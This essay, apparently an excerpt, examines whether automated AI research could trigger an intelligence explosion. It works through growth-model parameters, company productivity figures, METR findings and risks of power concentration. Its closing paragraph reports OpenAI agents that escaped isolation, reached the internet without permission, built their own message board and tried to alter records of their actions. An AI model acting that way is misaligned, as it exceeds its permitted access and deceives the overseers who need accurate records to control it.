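g = c × S^λ / A^β

- g is the rate at which technology improves, as a percentage per year.
- S is the number of researchers.
- λ is the parallel exponent, which sets how much extra researchers help.
- A is the level technology has already reached.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.
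- c is a constant.

The evidence for β comes largely from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but that by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

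The table shows what the model predicts at first if the number of researchers suddenly rises.

| λ | Twice as many researchers | A hundred times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times faster | 25 times faster |
| 1 | 2 times faster | 100 times faster |
| 1.4 | 2.6 times faster | 631 times faster |

Ord's estimate for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol was between 0.5 and 0.7. The last row uses 1.40, the value in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper. They don't apply it to a hundredfold increase, and I doubt that anyone should. A value above 1 means that the millionth researcher adds more than the first. That might happen in a small field where each newcomer brings a new speciality, but it is hard to believe that it would happen with millions of similar copies. Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the causes of diminishing returns.

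The number is an average of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three areas of AI research. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers. Computing power was also growing quickly at the time, so some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from the added computing power. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that empirical work on the question has so far used flawed data and models.

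### When would the loop feed itself?

Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if λ is smaller, progress slows. Economists usually express this as r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. Here r plays the same role as the neutron count in Yudkowsky's comparison.

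Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. However, for two of the three research areas, plausible values of r extend well below 1, where there would be no explosion.

The value of λ, the parallel exponent, is doubtful, but if r is right, a low λ would delay the explosion without preventing it. We can mainly estimate r from historical growth rates, since technology that grows 1.4 times as fast as the research workforce gives an r of 1.4 whatever λ is. If r is 1.4 and λ is 0.6, in the middle of Ord's range, then β must be about 0.43, and progress takes about three years to become ten times faster instead of 17 months.

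The value of λ matters far more for the initial jump, which the 17-month calculation leaves out. If a company replaced a few thousand people with a few million equally good copies, a thousandfold increase, research would go 63 times faster if λ is 0.6 and nearly 16,000 times faster if λ is 1.4. An increase that large is well outside the range of the data, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

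The simple model also leaves out computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a test on a small model may not show what works on a large one. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, more automated researchers on the same chips can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed.

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, raises a different problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that the standard model lets progress go as fast as we like if we add enough researchers, but no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try something, see what happened and try again. He proposes that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, and that better tools and organisation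 raise this limit over time.

The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than technology improves, an explosion happens later.
- If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

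Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Trammell thinks the similarity of AI copies is a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He still thinks automation will probably lead to an explosion, partly because copies can share code and results without years of training, and he expects developers to make future copies more varied.

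All these versions have trouble accounting for better minds. Chan and colleagues treat a more capable AI model as a larger number of researchers, but they admit that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. If so, improvements in ability would speed up research more than their model predicts. Their model is therefore much better suited to the forecast of many copies than to Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's forecasts.

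### What do the companies' figures show?

Anthropic has published the most about how far AI has taken over its own research. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that can write whole files. Citing company figures, Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. They also report that the share of research and development that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

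These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. They also measure who did the work, not how much faster it went. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code but people spend most of their time deciding what to test, research may speed up only a little. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, adds that the same graph shows no research tasks that AI completed fully autonomously. In OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, models working without human help reached 80 per cent reliability only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

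In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assume, from historical growth rates, that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so r is about 1. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

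They then estimated the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

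The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put the benefit at between 1.4 and 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point is increasing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than an average over more than a year suggests. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

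The newest evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to study its research from the inside. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes its finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

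This is better evidence than a staff survey, because outsiders did the analysis. But METR measured progress on Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, so nobody else can check the result. Critics also point out that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Ord distinguishes between an explosion, a one-off increase in speed and a gain that soon fizzles out. A single doubling fits all three, so we would need to see whether the next one comes sooner to tell them apart.

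### Who controls the minds?

None of these routes determines who would hold power, because many minds can have one owner. All the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run belonged to OpenAI, and the geniuses in Amodei's imaginary country would all run in a datacentre that somebody owns. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, which would put a very large collective under each company's management.

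Even a small lead could become important. The best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software 1.9 times as good. The gap would be larger if progress accelerated as Chan and colleagues calculate and a rival with the same number of chips followed the same path four months behind. By the time the leader was improving ten times as fast as today, its software would be about 18 times as good as the rival's. Rivals could narrow the gap by copying, but they can't easily copy a model that its developer uses only internally.

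Chan and colleagues worry that this would weaken the checks on companies and governments, which work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A government that had automated their jobs would need fewer people's consent. Chan and colleagues accept that these checks could be easier to preserve if the technology spreads to rivals.

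The third route doesn't guarantee dispersed power either. Even if thousands of firms traded the services of millions of agents, nearly all the agents could run on models from two or three developers. Those developers could raise prices, refuse customers or change how the agents behave.

A company can own a collective without controlling it, however. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation. They set up their own message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI owned all of them, but nobody there had told them to do this.
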